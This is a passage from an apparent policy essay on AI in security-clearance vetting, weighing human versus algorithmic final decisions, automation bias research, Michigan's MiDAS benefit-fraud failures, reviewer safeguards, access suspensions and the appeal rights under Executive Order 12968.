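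Only the part of the argument about responsibility survives this objection. An adjudicator can be questioned at a hearing, and a superior can overrule, retrain or dismiss one who decides badly. None of this makes sense for a model. The officials who bought the model can answer for it in general, but they will probably know nothing about Helen's case. This kind of responsibility requires either a fresh decision by a person or a sign-off by someone who could defend the result without reading from the AI's draft. An appeal also provides it, but late, and only for employees willing to bring one.

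### One mistake, many people

Suppose 100 innocent employees have each sent money abroad for a relative's funeral. Twenty adjudicators share the cases, and each has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking such payments for a sign of foreign influence. On average, they will wrongly flag 10 employees. A model with a 10 per cent chance of containing the same flaw would also wrongly flag 10 on average, but it would have a 90 per cent chance of flagging none of them and a 10 per cent chance of flagging all 100.

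The average harm is the same, but if a second adjudicator independently reviews each label, the expected number of wrong labels falls from 10 to 1, while running the same model again is likely to repeat the mistake. People in one office also tend to notice when colleagues reach opposite conclusions about similar cases, and a model that is always wrong in the same way produces no such disagreements.

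One advantage of a shared flaw is that a single correction can clear all 100 people, but somebody has to notice the pattern first. The Post Office failed to do so through years of complaints about Horizon.

People also share mistakes, especially when they have had the same training. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities told C4ISRNET that some AI errors about research ties "were the same human mistakes" that led to the China Initiative's failed prosecutions. Investigators had treated co-authorship as direct contact and old ties as current. A model trained on citation data and lists of past employers could easily make the same errors.

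The argument from repeated error therefore mainly supports independent judgement. A different AI model could in principle provide it, but eight of the ten models in the OrgForge-IT test blamed the same innocent employee. For now, a person is probably the better check, provided they reach a verdict before seeing the model's, as in a fresh decision. An appeal is a poor remedy for a shared flaw because each of the 100 employees has to object separately and keeps the label until then.

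### Seventy years of evidence for formulas

The most serious challenge to a human final decision comes from psychology. In 1954 Paul Meehl published a book comparing experts' predictions about people with predictions from statistical formulas, and researchers have repeated the comparison ever since. Grove and Meehl (1996) reviewed 136 such studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, an expert thinks about the information and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the answer. The mechanical method was almost always as good or better.

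Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, compared formulas with expert judgement across studies of health and behaviour and found the formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. The formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and in most of the others the two methods performed about equally well. Experts did better in no more than 5 per cent of studies, according to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The formulas' lead was larger when the experts had information from interviews, which is a problem for a vetting process that relies on interviews.

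Having a person correct an algorithm's decisions may not help. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* warns that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. Abandoning a good tool can also make results worse. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. The people who took over the decisions found defective pipes far less often, according to Huq.

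People are also bad at interpreting the numbers software gives them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes the prosecutor's fallacy of confusing the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence with the chance that a person who matches is innocent. An analyst who hears that a system flags only 2 per cent of innocent staff may conclude that a flagged employee is 98 per cent likely to be guilty, when the correct figure in the worked example is 0.4 per cent.

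Having people make the final decision did not protect Sally Clark, an English mother whose two baby sons died in similar circumstances, the second in 1998. A paediatrician told the jury that the chance of two such deaths from natural causes was 1 in 73 million. He had multiplied the chance of one death by itself, which assumes that nothing in a family's genes or home could make both deaths more likely. The jury convicted Clark of murder, and an appeal court later reversed the verdict.

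Human adjudicators can also be inconsistent and prejudiced. The strictest of six interpreters in the polygraph experiment would have failed nearly three times as many innocent people as the most lenient. People also brought all 77 of the China Initiative's cases. About 30 per cent of these accused academics of hiding Chinese partners or funding, though often the academics had no duty to disclose the ties or the ties did not exist. A jury found only one professor guilty, C4ISRNET reports. Prejudice is at least easier to test for in a model, because an auditor can run it twice on the same file with only the surname changed, while an adjudicator would remember the first file.

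Finally, human decisions are slow and expensive. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts to staff and contractors. Rojas was talking about government IT in general, and he would let AI agents run alone only with minimal privileges and on well-protected networks. In vetting, a staff shortage could leave a real insider threat with access to secrets for weeks while the alert waited in a queue.

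Together these points make a strong case against requiring a human final decision. An innocent employee's main interest is in not being wrongly labeled. If a person would wrongly label 100 people and a model only 50, insisting on the person on principle would harm 50 more innocent people. Huq therefore proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes the idea more broadly, as a right to better decisions by humans or machines.

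### How well this evidence applies to vetting

The comparisons between experts and formulas depend on outcomes that someone later observes. A hospital can find out whether a patient relapsed. A court learns whether a defendant it released came back for trial, although it never learns what a defendant it jailed would have done. A vetting agency usually doesn't learn whether someone who keeps their access is a spy, because most spies escape notice for years, and it never learns whether someone whose access it removed would have become one.

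If a formula detected 80 per cent of spies and adjudicators detected 72 per cent, a difference similar to the one Grove and colleagues found, a researcher would need to test each method on about 440 known spies to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming the difference. Herbig counted only 209 American offenders over nearly 70 years, so the formula could be better without anyone being able to prove it.

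Supporters of human adjudicators cannot prove that people catch more spies either, and they would be wrong to count the lack of evidence in their favour. But researchers can measure how many innocent people each method flags, since nearly everybody is innocent. They can also test predictions about more common problems, such as whether an employee who has missed payments will default again, and a formula may well make those predictions better than an adjudicator.

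Grove and Meehl also compare ways of combining information already collected, so their evidence is no reason to stop looking for Helen's loan statement. An agency could have an investigator gather the facts, a formula weigh them, and an adjudicator review the result and take responsibility for it. This would follow the research more closely than free-form human judgement does, and would still leave room for facts missing from the database.

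The warning about human review depends on how often the software is right. If a decision has only two possible outcomes, a reviewer improves accuracy only when more than half of their changes correct a mistake. When software is right 90 per cent of the time, nine in ten random overrides will introduce an error. But in the worked example, about 99.6 per cent of alerts are wrong if the employer treats them as verdicts. A reviewer who dismissed alerts at random would nearly always be correct, though useless for catching insiders. The evidence against human review is stronger where a later AI stage has already removed most of the false alerts.

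Huq's own limits on automation probably exclude most decisions to revoke a clearance. Huq would let machines decide where there are many cases and enough past data to predict well, but not where there is nothing measurable to predict or where the decision is partly moral. There is far too little data on espionage, and the whole-person rule requires adjudicators to consider motives and whether the conduct was voluntary, which are at least partly moral questions. Simple clearances, which agencies process in large numbers, fit Huq's conditions much better.

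The risk of delay is a good reason to let software act quickly, but it can do so without labelling anyone. INSA, which wants people to make the judgements, also lists automatic access restrictions among the uses of AI. If software paused every flagged account in the worked example for one hour, innocent staff would lose about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. That loss may be justified if it stops a large theft in progress, but the need to act quickly is a poor reason to leave accounts blocked until somebody has time to look. Where staff are short, clear-only software would save most of the work without letting a machine label anyone.

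### If the model were very accurate

Suppose that a future model is right 99 per cent of the time when it labels someone an insider, and detects 80 per cent of insiders. For the employer with 100,000 staff, it would label 8 insiders and, on average, 0.08 innocent people, or about one innocent person for every 12 employers of that size. To support such a claim with a trial, an employer would need to test about 3.7 million innocent people without a false positive, nearly as many people as DCSA's vetting services cover. An agency should therefore be sceptical of any vendor who claims this accuracy.

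If such a model existed, the argument from context would be much weaker, because the model would have to be either using the context or producing accurate results without it. Repeated error would matter less, although the few remaining mistakes might all affect the same kind of employee. The argument from individual evidence would matter more, since the employer would be in the position of the jury that is 95 per cent sure about Tice. The demand for someone who can answer for the decision would be unaffected, because it does not depend on accuracy.

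With a model this accurate, a human decision would also wrongly clear more insiders than it spared innocent people. A reviewer who wrongly clears 10 per cent of insiders and correctly clears 95 per cent of innocent people would clear 0.8 insiders and spare 0.08 innocent people, or about ten insiders for each innocent person. With today's kind of alert, the same reviewer spares about 2,400 innocent people for each insider wrongly cleared. Someone who supports human decisions only because people are more accurate should be willing to give them up if models become this good.

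Yet the employer would then have only about eight cases to investigate. It could spend weeks on each one, looking for a copied file, an unexplained payment or a meeting with a foreign officer. If the model was right, there would often be something to find, and the employer could base the label on that evidence instead of the score. The cost of human review, one of the best arguments against it today, would almost disappear.

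## Keeping human review from becoming automatic approval

An agency can require a person to make a fresh decision and still get automatic approval. A reviewer with too many files reads the software's score, skims its summary and agrees. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, can lead a reviewer to act on a wrong suggestion or to overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. In both cases, the signed file looks the same as one from a careful review.

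### How far people follow wrong advice

Researchers usually measure automation bias by giving people some wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI rating attached, and 12 of the 40 ratings were deliberately wrong. When the rating was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

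*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 259 US clinicians chose treatments for hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. When the AI was wrong, 50 per cent of the clinicians' decisions were right, compared with 62 per cent without it. Unnecessary treatment, the nearest equivalent to a wrong label, rose from 40 to 55 per cent of the decisions where no treatment was needed. Nobody knows whether vetting staff would react as strongly. If their error rate also rose by 15 percentage points, a reviewer who would otherwise confirm wrong labels for 5 per cent of the 2,000 innocent people in the earlier example would do so for 20 per cent, or 400 people instead of 100.

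Jabbour and colleagues tested one possible remedy by hiding the AI's prediction when it was likely to be wrong and showing a message that the model deferred to the clinician. Unnecessary treatment fell back to 41 per cent, but clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent without AI. They had ticked a box to confirm that a deferral was not an opinion, yet some may still have taken it as a sign that nothing was wrong. A vetting reviewer could make the same mistake with a file that has no score.

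Other experiments found much weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimate from an image and then saw the AI's. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a right answer in the other 38, which were about 7 per cent of all assessments. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but no more frequent.

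Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 young, university-educated members of the public. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. After adjustment for other differences between the groups, the public followed wrong AI advice about 18 per cent of the time and the cadets about 8 per cent. Training may explain the gap, though the experiment could not prove it. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. The number of trials suggests that this figure includes people whose first answer was already right, so it probably overstates their distrust.

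The pathologists and cadets deferred less than the radiologists, perhaps partly because they committed to an answer before they saw the advice, though their work also differed in many other ways. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The evidence for it was much weaker where experts did something close to their real job than where paid online participants judged matters in which they had no stake. This is mildly encouraging for vetting, although the radiologists, who deferred more, were also experts doing their real job.

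### The European Commission's experiment

Even weak influence can matter if it always pushes in the same direction. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

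The professionals followed the fair and generic AIs equally often, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55 per cent of the time. Yet this was enough to change who got chosen. Professionals working alone had favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those with the generic AI favoured men.

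Gaudeul and colleagues also found that reviewers overrode the fair AI partly to pick the kind of applicant they liked. In later interviews, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The stakes were only a few euros, so the experiment is weak evidence of how professionals behave in a real appointment, but it is better evidence that a warning and a right to override are not enough. EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission team, concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

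### Explanations, fatigue and fear

Developers often add explanations to an AI's output to help reviewers notice mistakes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. An explanation that a score is high because of night-time sign-ins and a missed payment may sound convincing, but it doesn't help the reviewer find out whether the employee is ill. Links to the leave record and the lender's statement would let the reviewer check.

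The software can also distort a reviewer's sense of how common malicious insiders are. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people diagnose colds, influenza and dengue fever with an AI's help. When the AI had learned from data with too many dengue cases, it reinforced people's tendency to ignore how rare dengue is. The experiment was small, but detectors in this field often learn from datasets such as CERT, and in one common version of CERT 7 per cent of staff are malicious.

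False alarms tire reviewers. In the worked example, a reviewer would see about 250 innocent people for every insider and will be tempted to take the quickest option. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If confirming a label takes one click and closing a case takes a form and a supervisor's approval, tired reviewers will confirm too many labels.

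Fear also makes reviewers more likely to confirm flags. The best threshold for an employer depends partly on F, the harm of flagging an innocent person. But a reviewer who would lose their job for clearing a spy, and would hear nothing more about an innocent person they had labelled, has a personal F close to zero, so their safest choice is to confirm every flag.

Judges seem to respond to similar pressure. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites evidence from several parts of the United States that judges often override an algorithm's advice to release a defendant, and so jail more people. Fear of blame is a plausible explanation, since the public may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime but will never learn which jailed defendants would not have committed one.

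### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions by machines alone, 14 stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can reliably notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, an assumption most research contradicts. Governments adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than staff, but then rely on the same staff to catch the algorithms' errors.

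On this argument, a rule requiring oversight can do more harm than no rule. It reassures officials and the public, so an agency can adopt a system it would otherwise have had to improve or reject. It also gives the agency someone to blame. After a false facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The people who chose to use it had far more control over that error rate than the detective did.

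Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to get public approval before using the algorithm. Vetting agencies could not easily publish everything, since the Pentagon does not normally disclose its criteria, but an inspector general or a congressional committee could examine the evidence in private.

Most replies accept Green's evidence but are more hopeful about what good design can achieve. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree that bad oversight creates an illusion of control and can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They say reviewers need, among other things, the right information, the ability to interpret it, and the authority and time to act. They also want other people to look across many cases for patterns that a reviewer handling one file at a time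 will miss. When they applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. An agency that only adds a second signature could create the same problem.

Others would make oversight depend on tests. Walter (2023) argues that agencies should use human monitors only where evidence shows that the monitors prevent harm in the case at hand. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* notes that child-welfare experts have corrected bad algorithmic advice, but also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. Green's position is similar to that of those who want tests, since Green would also allow human oversight supported by evidence.

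One part of Green's argument does not fit vetting well. Green says that if officials trust an algorithm only when people frequently override it, they should improve it or stop using it. Taken literally, this would rule out the system in the worked example, even if its alerts only opened a file. Green's objection applies fully once the software recommends a label. An agency should then ask whether it would use the recommendation if it knew that reviewers would usually agree with it.

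### Michigan's benefit-fraud system

Michigan's experience allows a comparison of findings made with and without human involvement. In October 2013, the state began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had committed unemployment-benefit fraud. Government Technology reports that the system ran without human backup until August 2015 and covered cases going back to 2007. A law professor who worked with claimants told Michigan Public (2015) that it had replaced human adjudicators.

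The accusations did serious harm. The law set penalties of 400 per cent, according to the Associated Press (2017). The state also took money from people's wages and tax refunds, and it eventually dropped criminal charges against 186 people, WKAR (2017) reports. An early review of about 22,000 computer-only findings put the error rate at 93 per cent, a figure that people still often quote. The final review covered many more cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results for people who had not appealed:

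| How the agency reached the finding | Fraud findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Human involvement seems to have helped a great deal. Only 15% of the computer-only findings were right, compared with 56% of those where an investigator took part, which is about a sevenfold improvement in the odds. But the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of case they received.

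A sevenfold improvement would be far too little for vetting, because in the worked example it would still leave about 35 innocent people labelled for every insider. The results of Michigan's investigators looked tolerable only because real fraud is much more common than spying.

The kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The computer had found a real discrepancy, but the agency had wrongly called it fraud. In other cases, an employer had reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later found that the claimant had not earned that money in the weeks they claimed benefits. An investigator who only confirmed that the figures did not match would have missed both mistakes. To judge intent, someone had to find out what the claimant knew and why they had filled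 in the form as they did.

Involving staff also did not ensure that people understood the accusation. The agency said in autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. In April 2016 the state's auditor found that the agency still needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). In the year to September 2016, after computer-only fraud decisions had ended, judges reversed or modified 41 per cent of the agency's decisions in the cases before them. The agency explained that hearings often brought out facts it had not had before.

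Michigan has since passed a law forbidding fraud findings without human verification. The 22,589 findings that involved an investigator might well have satisfied that law, yet the agency later reversed 44 per cent of them. By early 2019, the state had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). Bridge Michigan reports that the state later awarded a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

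### What a real review requires

A vetting rule therefore has to specify what the reviewer does. Reviewers should record their own view before they see the software's score or recommendation. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of user reviews, the summaries influenced people most when they came first and were negative. A vetting alert is always negative, and the reviewer knows the software raised it, so hiding the score removes only part of the software's influence. The employer can reduce the rest by telling reviewers how many alerts turn out to be false positives.

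Recording a reviewer's first view also leaves evidence. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove that automation bias affected a decision under the European Union's AI law. If a reviewer wrote "close the case" at 10:00, saw a score of 96 at 10:05 and confirmed the label at 10:10 without any new facts, an auditor would have more solid evidence to examine.

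The reviewer also needs the underlying records, since an AI summary may leave out the facts that would clear the person. The summary can help by citing the page that supports each claim. For Helen, the bereaved planner, the reviewer would then see the lender's statement with its dates, as well as a line reporting a $24,000 default.

Reviewers must be able to close a case without asking permission. Otherwise the easiest way to finish a file is to agree with the software. Reviewers with this freedom may dismiss a real warning, as an FBI supervisor did with the report of unexplained cash in Robert Hanssen's house. A second reviewer can re-examine a random sample of closed cases and every closed case that involves especially dangerous access. The employer should judge reviewers on how well they looked into a case, since a careful reviewer will sometimes clear a real spy.

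Training should include practice with the tool's typical mistakes. In the clinicians' experiment, hiding bad predictions increased missed treatments by 13 percentage points among those who had never used such tools at work, but by 2 points among those who had. The experienced group also contained more physicians, so experience may not fully explain the difference. Green notes that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, so training cannot replace the other requirements.

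Finally, the reviewer should write reasons that refer to facts. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025), a US national laboratory's report on nuclear security, says staff should be able to explain every decision that affects someone's livelihood. "High score, consistent with insider risk" does not explain a decision. A reason such as "Copied designs from a project they had never worked on, and the project's manager had not asked them to" does, and the employee can respond to it. An auditor can check the written reasons by deleting every mention of the score and seeing whether any reason remains.

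These requirements are sensible, but they may not be enough. *AI Watchdog* says that in simple decision tasks, making people commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's is more reliable than giving them explanations. But it also cites an experiment in which 373 participants assessed the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent, and three measures to force more careful thought all failed to reduce the AI's influence. That task is closer to vetting than identifying aircraft is, so an agency should test the method on its own reviewers before relying on it.

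### Structured professional judgement

Reviewers also need a consistent way to weigh what they find. In structured professional judgement, an expert works through a fixed list of factors, looks for evidence on each, and then judges how they fit together in the case. A list for workplace violence might include threats, a fascination with weapons and a recent dismissal. The expert does not just add up points, because one explicit threat with a date and a plan may outweigh ten vaguer signs.

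DCSA's insider-threat centre plans to combine AI with two checklists of this kind, WAVR-21 for workplace violence and TRAP-18 for terrorism. MeriTalk reports that James Shappell, the centre's director, said the checklists "already have research behind them" and that matching the agency's data to them would reveal gaps. The work is part of a planned system for the whole Defense Department.

The plan's fixed list makes a reviewer look for evidence that the software never collected, and it lets two reviewers who disagree find the factor on which they differ. But tools for assessing violence may be of little use for judging who will sell secrets. Research on how trained people perform with a list also doesn't show that software can fill it in. If AI completes the 21 items first, the reviewer will face 21 suggestions instead of one. The reviewer should therefore complete the list from the records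 and only then compare it with the software's version.

Another reason for caution is that, in research comparing the two, formulas usually make the final weighing of factors as well as experts do, or better. An agency could record experts' ratings for each factor along with their overall judgement, then check whether a simple formula would have predicted common problems, such as repeated security violations, more accurately than the experts did.

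### The staff it takes

Suppose a proper review takes six hours on average, including time to confirm identity, obtain records, question the person and write reasons. The 2,000 or so alerts in the worked example would then take 12,000 hours. A full-time reviewer has perhaps 1,600 hours a year for cases after leave, training and meetings, so the employer would need 7.5 reviewers.

An employer that hires only two reviewers can give each alert 96 minutes, even if its policy requires more. It can reduce the work without rushing reviews by raising the threshold, dropping poor indicators or letting software close harmless alerts. If clear-only software left 407 alerts, as in the earlier example, reviewing them would take about 2,440 hours, or the work of one and a half reviewers.

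At the Commerce Department's wage cost, 7.5 reviewers would cost roughly $840,000 a year, a small fraction of the $18.6 million cost of suspending every wrongly flagged employee for a month. Even an employer that cared only about money would have good reason to pay for careful reviews if they shortened suspensions.

### Testing the reviewers

An employer can look for signs that review has become automatic, but most of them have possible innocent explanations.

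| Warning sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|
| A reviewer agrees with nearly every recommendation | The software is nearly always right about these cases |
| Reviews take minutes when the file takes an hour to read | Many of the alerts are duplicates |
| Different files contain identical reasons | The reviewer adds specific facts to a standard legal phrase |
| Reviewers miss mistakes that the employer planted | The mistakes were too subtle for any careful reader |

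Planted mistakes provide the strongest evidence of whether reviewers check the AI's output, because the employer knows the right answer. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes secretly adding deliberate errors to an AI's output and checking whether the user rejects them. In vetting, the summary might claim that an employee hid a debt when the file contains the employee's own report of it. Other planted cases should combine a low score with records of a serious breach, or reviewers could pass by dismissing everything. The files should describe invented people, so a failed test cannot harm anybody.

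A few tests are not enough to show that a reviewer is reliable. A reviewer who misses one planted mistake in five still has about an 11 per cent chance of catching ten out of ten. Thirty tests without a miss would support the claim that a reviewer misses fewer than about 10 per cent of planted mistakes. At six hours each, 30 tests for each of 7.5 reviewers would take 1,350 hours, nearly another full-time post. A smaller employer could spread 30 tests across the whole team, but this would measure the team's overall accuracy, not each reviewer's.

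A high override rate does not by itself show that human review is working, although some regulators treat frequent disagreement as a sign of real oversight. According to Green, European and British guidance says that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with an algorithm too often. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and two reviewers each override 10 per cent. The first overrides exactly the 100 wrong ones and leaves no errors. The second overrides 100 at random, correcting about 10 errors and introducing about 90, so the total rises from 100 to about 180. In the Commission's experiment, professionals departed from the AI's advice very often, but the biased AI still changed whom they chose.

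Two better measures, which von Felten and colleagues used in their experiment, depend on having a record of the reviewer's first view:

self-reliance = right first views kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first views that met wrong advice

AI reliance = wrong first views changed after right advice ÷ all wrong first views that met right advice

A reviewer who always follows the software's advice scores 0 on self-reliance and 1 on AI reliance, while one who never changes their mind scores 1 and 0. If a reviewer's first view is right in 20 planted cases with wrong advice, and the reviewer keeps it in 15, self-reliance is 0.75. The reviewer gave up a right answer after seeing the software's advice in the other quarter of those cases. If most of the team score badly on the same kind of case, the employer should look at the display, the workload and the software before it disciplines anyone.

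## Suspending access, giving notice and hearing appeals

A careful review may take only a few hours of an analyst's time, but it can take months to finish because lenders, courts and foreign banks answer slowly. The employer has to decide what the person may still see and do in the meantime. A spy who keeps access could do damage every day, but a long suspension could ruin an innocent employee.

### Access while a case is open

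An employer has at least four options, which it can combine.

| Measure | Speed | What an innocent employee loses | How easily the employer can undo it | Who should approve it, and when to review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer supervision | A day or so | Some privacy | Easily, if few colleagues noticed | Security officer; after 30 days |
| Narrower access | Minutes, if the files are well separated | Part of the job | Easily, unless someone else has taken over the work | Security officer; after 14 days |
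| Paid leave | A day or so | The work, and perhaps a promotion | The job remains, but colleagues know about the absence | Head of security; after 7 days |
| Full suspension without pay | Minutes | The work and the salary | Back pay replaces the wages, but not a house sold in the meantime | Senior official outside the security office; after 3 days, then monthly |

The last column is a proposal, based on the principle that a harsher measure should have a more senior approver and an earlier review. Actual rules can be much looser. At the US Justice Department, the security division of each component, such as the FBI, can suspend a clearance immediately, and no rule limits how long the suspension can last.

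The Navy used milder measures with Thomas Egan, a labourer at a base that repaired nuclear-armed submarines. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), he had only limited duties during his security investigation and could not board any submarine. After denying him a clearance, the Navy put him on administrative leave while it decided whether to remove him. It could not move him to a less sensitive job because the base had none.

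A harsher measure is worth adding when the extra damage it would prevent outweighs the extra harm to an innocent person. If p is the chance that the employee is an insider, the condition is:

p × extra damage prevented > (1 − p) × extra harm to an innocent employee

Suppose an insider could do $1 million of damage while the case is open. Narrower access would prevent 80 per cent of that and cost $1,000 in lost work. A month's full suspension would prevent all of it and cost $9,300, the monthly wage figure from the Commerce Department case. Narrowing access is worthwhile once p is above about 0.12 per cent, but moving from narrower access to full suspension is worthwhile only above about 4 per cent. In the worked example, p was 0.4 per cent after the first alert and about 6.5 per cent for people not cleared by a good review. The employer should therefore narrow access at once and suspend only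 the people the reviewer could not clear.

Whether an alert alone justifies full suspension depends heavily on the job. If the employee could do $300 million of damage, as Robert Hanssen did, full suspension would be worthwhile even if the chance that the employee is a threat were only about 1 in 7,200, so the employer should act on the alert alone. It could still pay the employee during the suspension, because stopping the salary would not protect any secrets.

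### How long suspensions last

The calculation assumed that a case takes a month. Some take far longer, as the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Notification of Concerns Regarding the Department of Justice's Compliance with Whistleblower Protections* (2024) documents. Over five years, the FBI suspended the clearances of 106 employees for six months or more. On average, 527 days passed before the bureau revoked or restored the clearance or the employee left. This average overstates the length of a typical suspension because it excludes those under six months, but it also excludes any time spent challenging the bureau's first decision.

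The FBI requires its employees to hold a Top Secret clearance, so when it suspends a clearance, it also bars the employee from its buildings and stops their pay indefinitely. One employee waited about 15 months for a decision to revoke their clearance, then four more months for the information behind that decision. After more than two years without pay, the employee was still waiting for an answer to their request for reconsideration.

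At the Commerce Department's wage rate, an employee suspended without pay for 527 days would lose about $160,000. If suspension cost that much in the example above, it would be better than narrower access only if the employee were at least about 45 per cent likely to be an insider. The true threshold would be lower, because a real insider could do more damage in that time, but it would probably still be well above the 6.5 per cent probability that a good review produces.

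To keep suspensions from dragging on, the department required its components to report every month on any that lasted longer than 90 days. The FBI told the inspector general that it had not been doing so, and had apparently stopped during the pandemic. Some delays were easier to justify because a misconduct investigation was running at the same time.

Unpaid suspension also gives an agency little reason to hurry, since the employee bears the cost of the delay. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General warned that an agency could misuse the process by suspending a clearance knowing that the unpaid employee might resign. The FBI replied that alternatives would be hard to find. The Drug Enforcement Administration pointed out that suspended staff are still government employees, though they receive no pay. The inspector general wanted components to look for practicable alternatives in every case,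 such as duties that need no clearance, and to record the reason if there were none.

Federal law gives whistleblowers some extra protection. Someone who believes that a suspension is retaliation for a protected disclosure can appeal once it has lasted more than a year, unless the agency head certifies that a longer suspension is needed to prevent imminent harm. The Justice Department's procedure allowed such complaints only after a final decision to revoke, so an agency could block them by never deciding. The department agreed to change this. The one-year rule would not help an employee whose suspension resulted from a mistaken alert, because they would have no retaliation to allege.

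### What Executive Order 12968 guarantees

The main procedural rules for clearances are in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 12968* (1995), a presidential order on access to classified information. As issued, it gives people who are refused a clearance or lose one:

1. a written explanation, as detailed as national security permits
2. on request, the documents behind the decision, within 30 days
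3. a lawyer or other representative, at their own expense
4. a chance to reply in writing and ask for a review
5. written reasons for the result of the review, and the identity of whoever decided
6. a written appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field
7. a chance to appear in person at some point, before someone other than the investigators

*50 USC 435* also calls for minimum standards to ensure that people learn why their access is being denied or terminated and can respond to all the adverse information before the agency takes final action.

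These protections are useful against false positives, particularly the right to reply, which Helen, the bereaved planner in the earlier example, could use to send in the lender's statement. But they apply to refusals and revocations and do not mention suspensions, so an employee can lose access for a year and a half before any of them begins. The right to documents also extends only as far as the Freedom of Information Act or the Privacy Act would allow. Since ODNI's continuous-vetting records are partly exempt from the Privacy Act, that right may be weakest in cases that began with an automated check.

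An agency can also withhold any of these procedures if its head or principal deputy certifies that providing it would reveal classified information and damage national security. If the agency head finds that none of the procedures is consistent with national security, he or she can end access without them. Nobody can challenge either finding under the order, which states that its section on reviews "creates no procedural or substantive rights".

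An employee can also lose access without any right of appeal, because an agency's decision that they no longer need classified information for their work is conclusive. A manager who was uneasy about an alert could therefore end someone's access by moving them to a job that doesn't require it. The order does make it easy to restore eligibility within five years of the last investigation if the person stays with the same employer, but only if no information suggests that they may no longer qualify. An unresolved alert might count as such information, which is another reason to close alerts properly.

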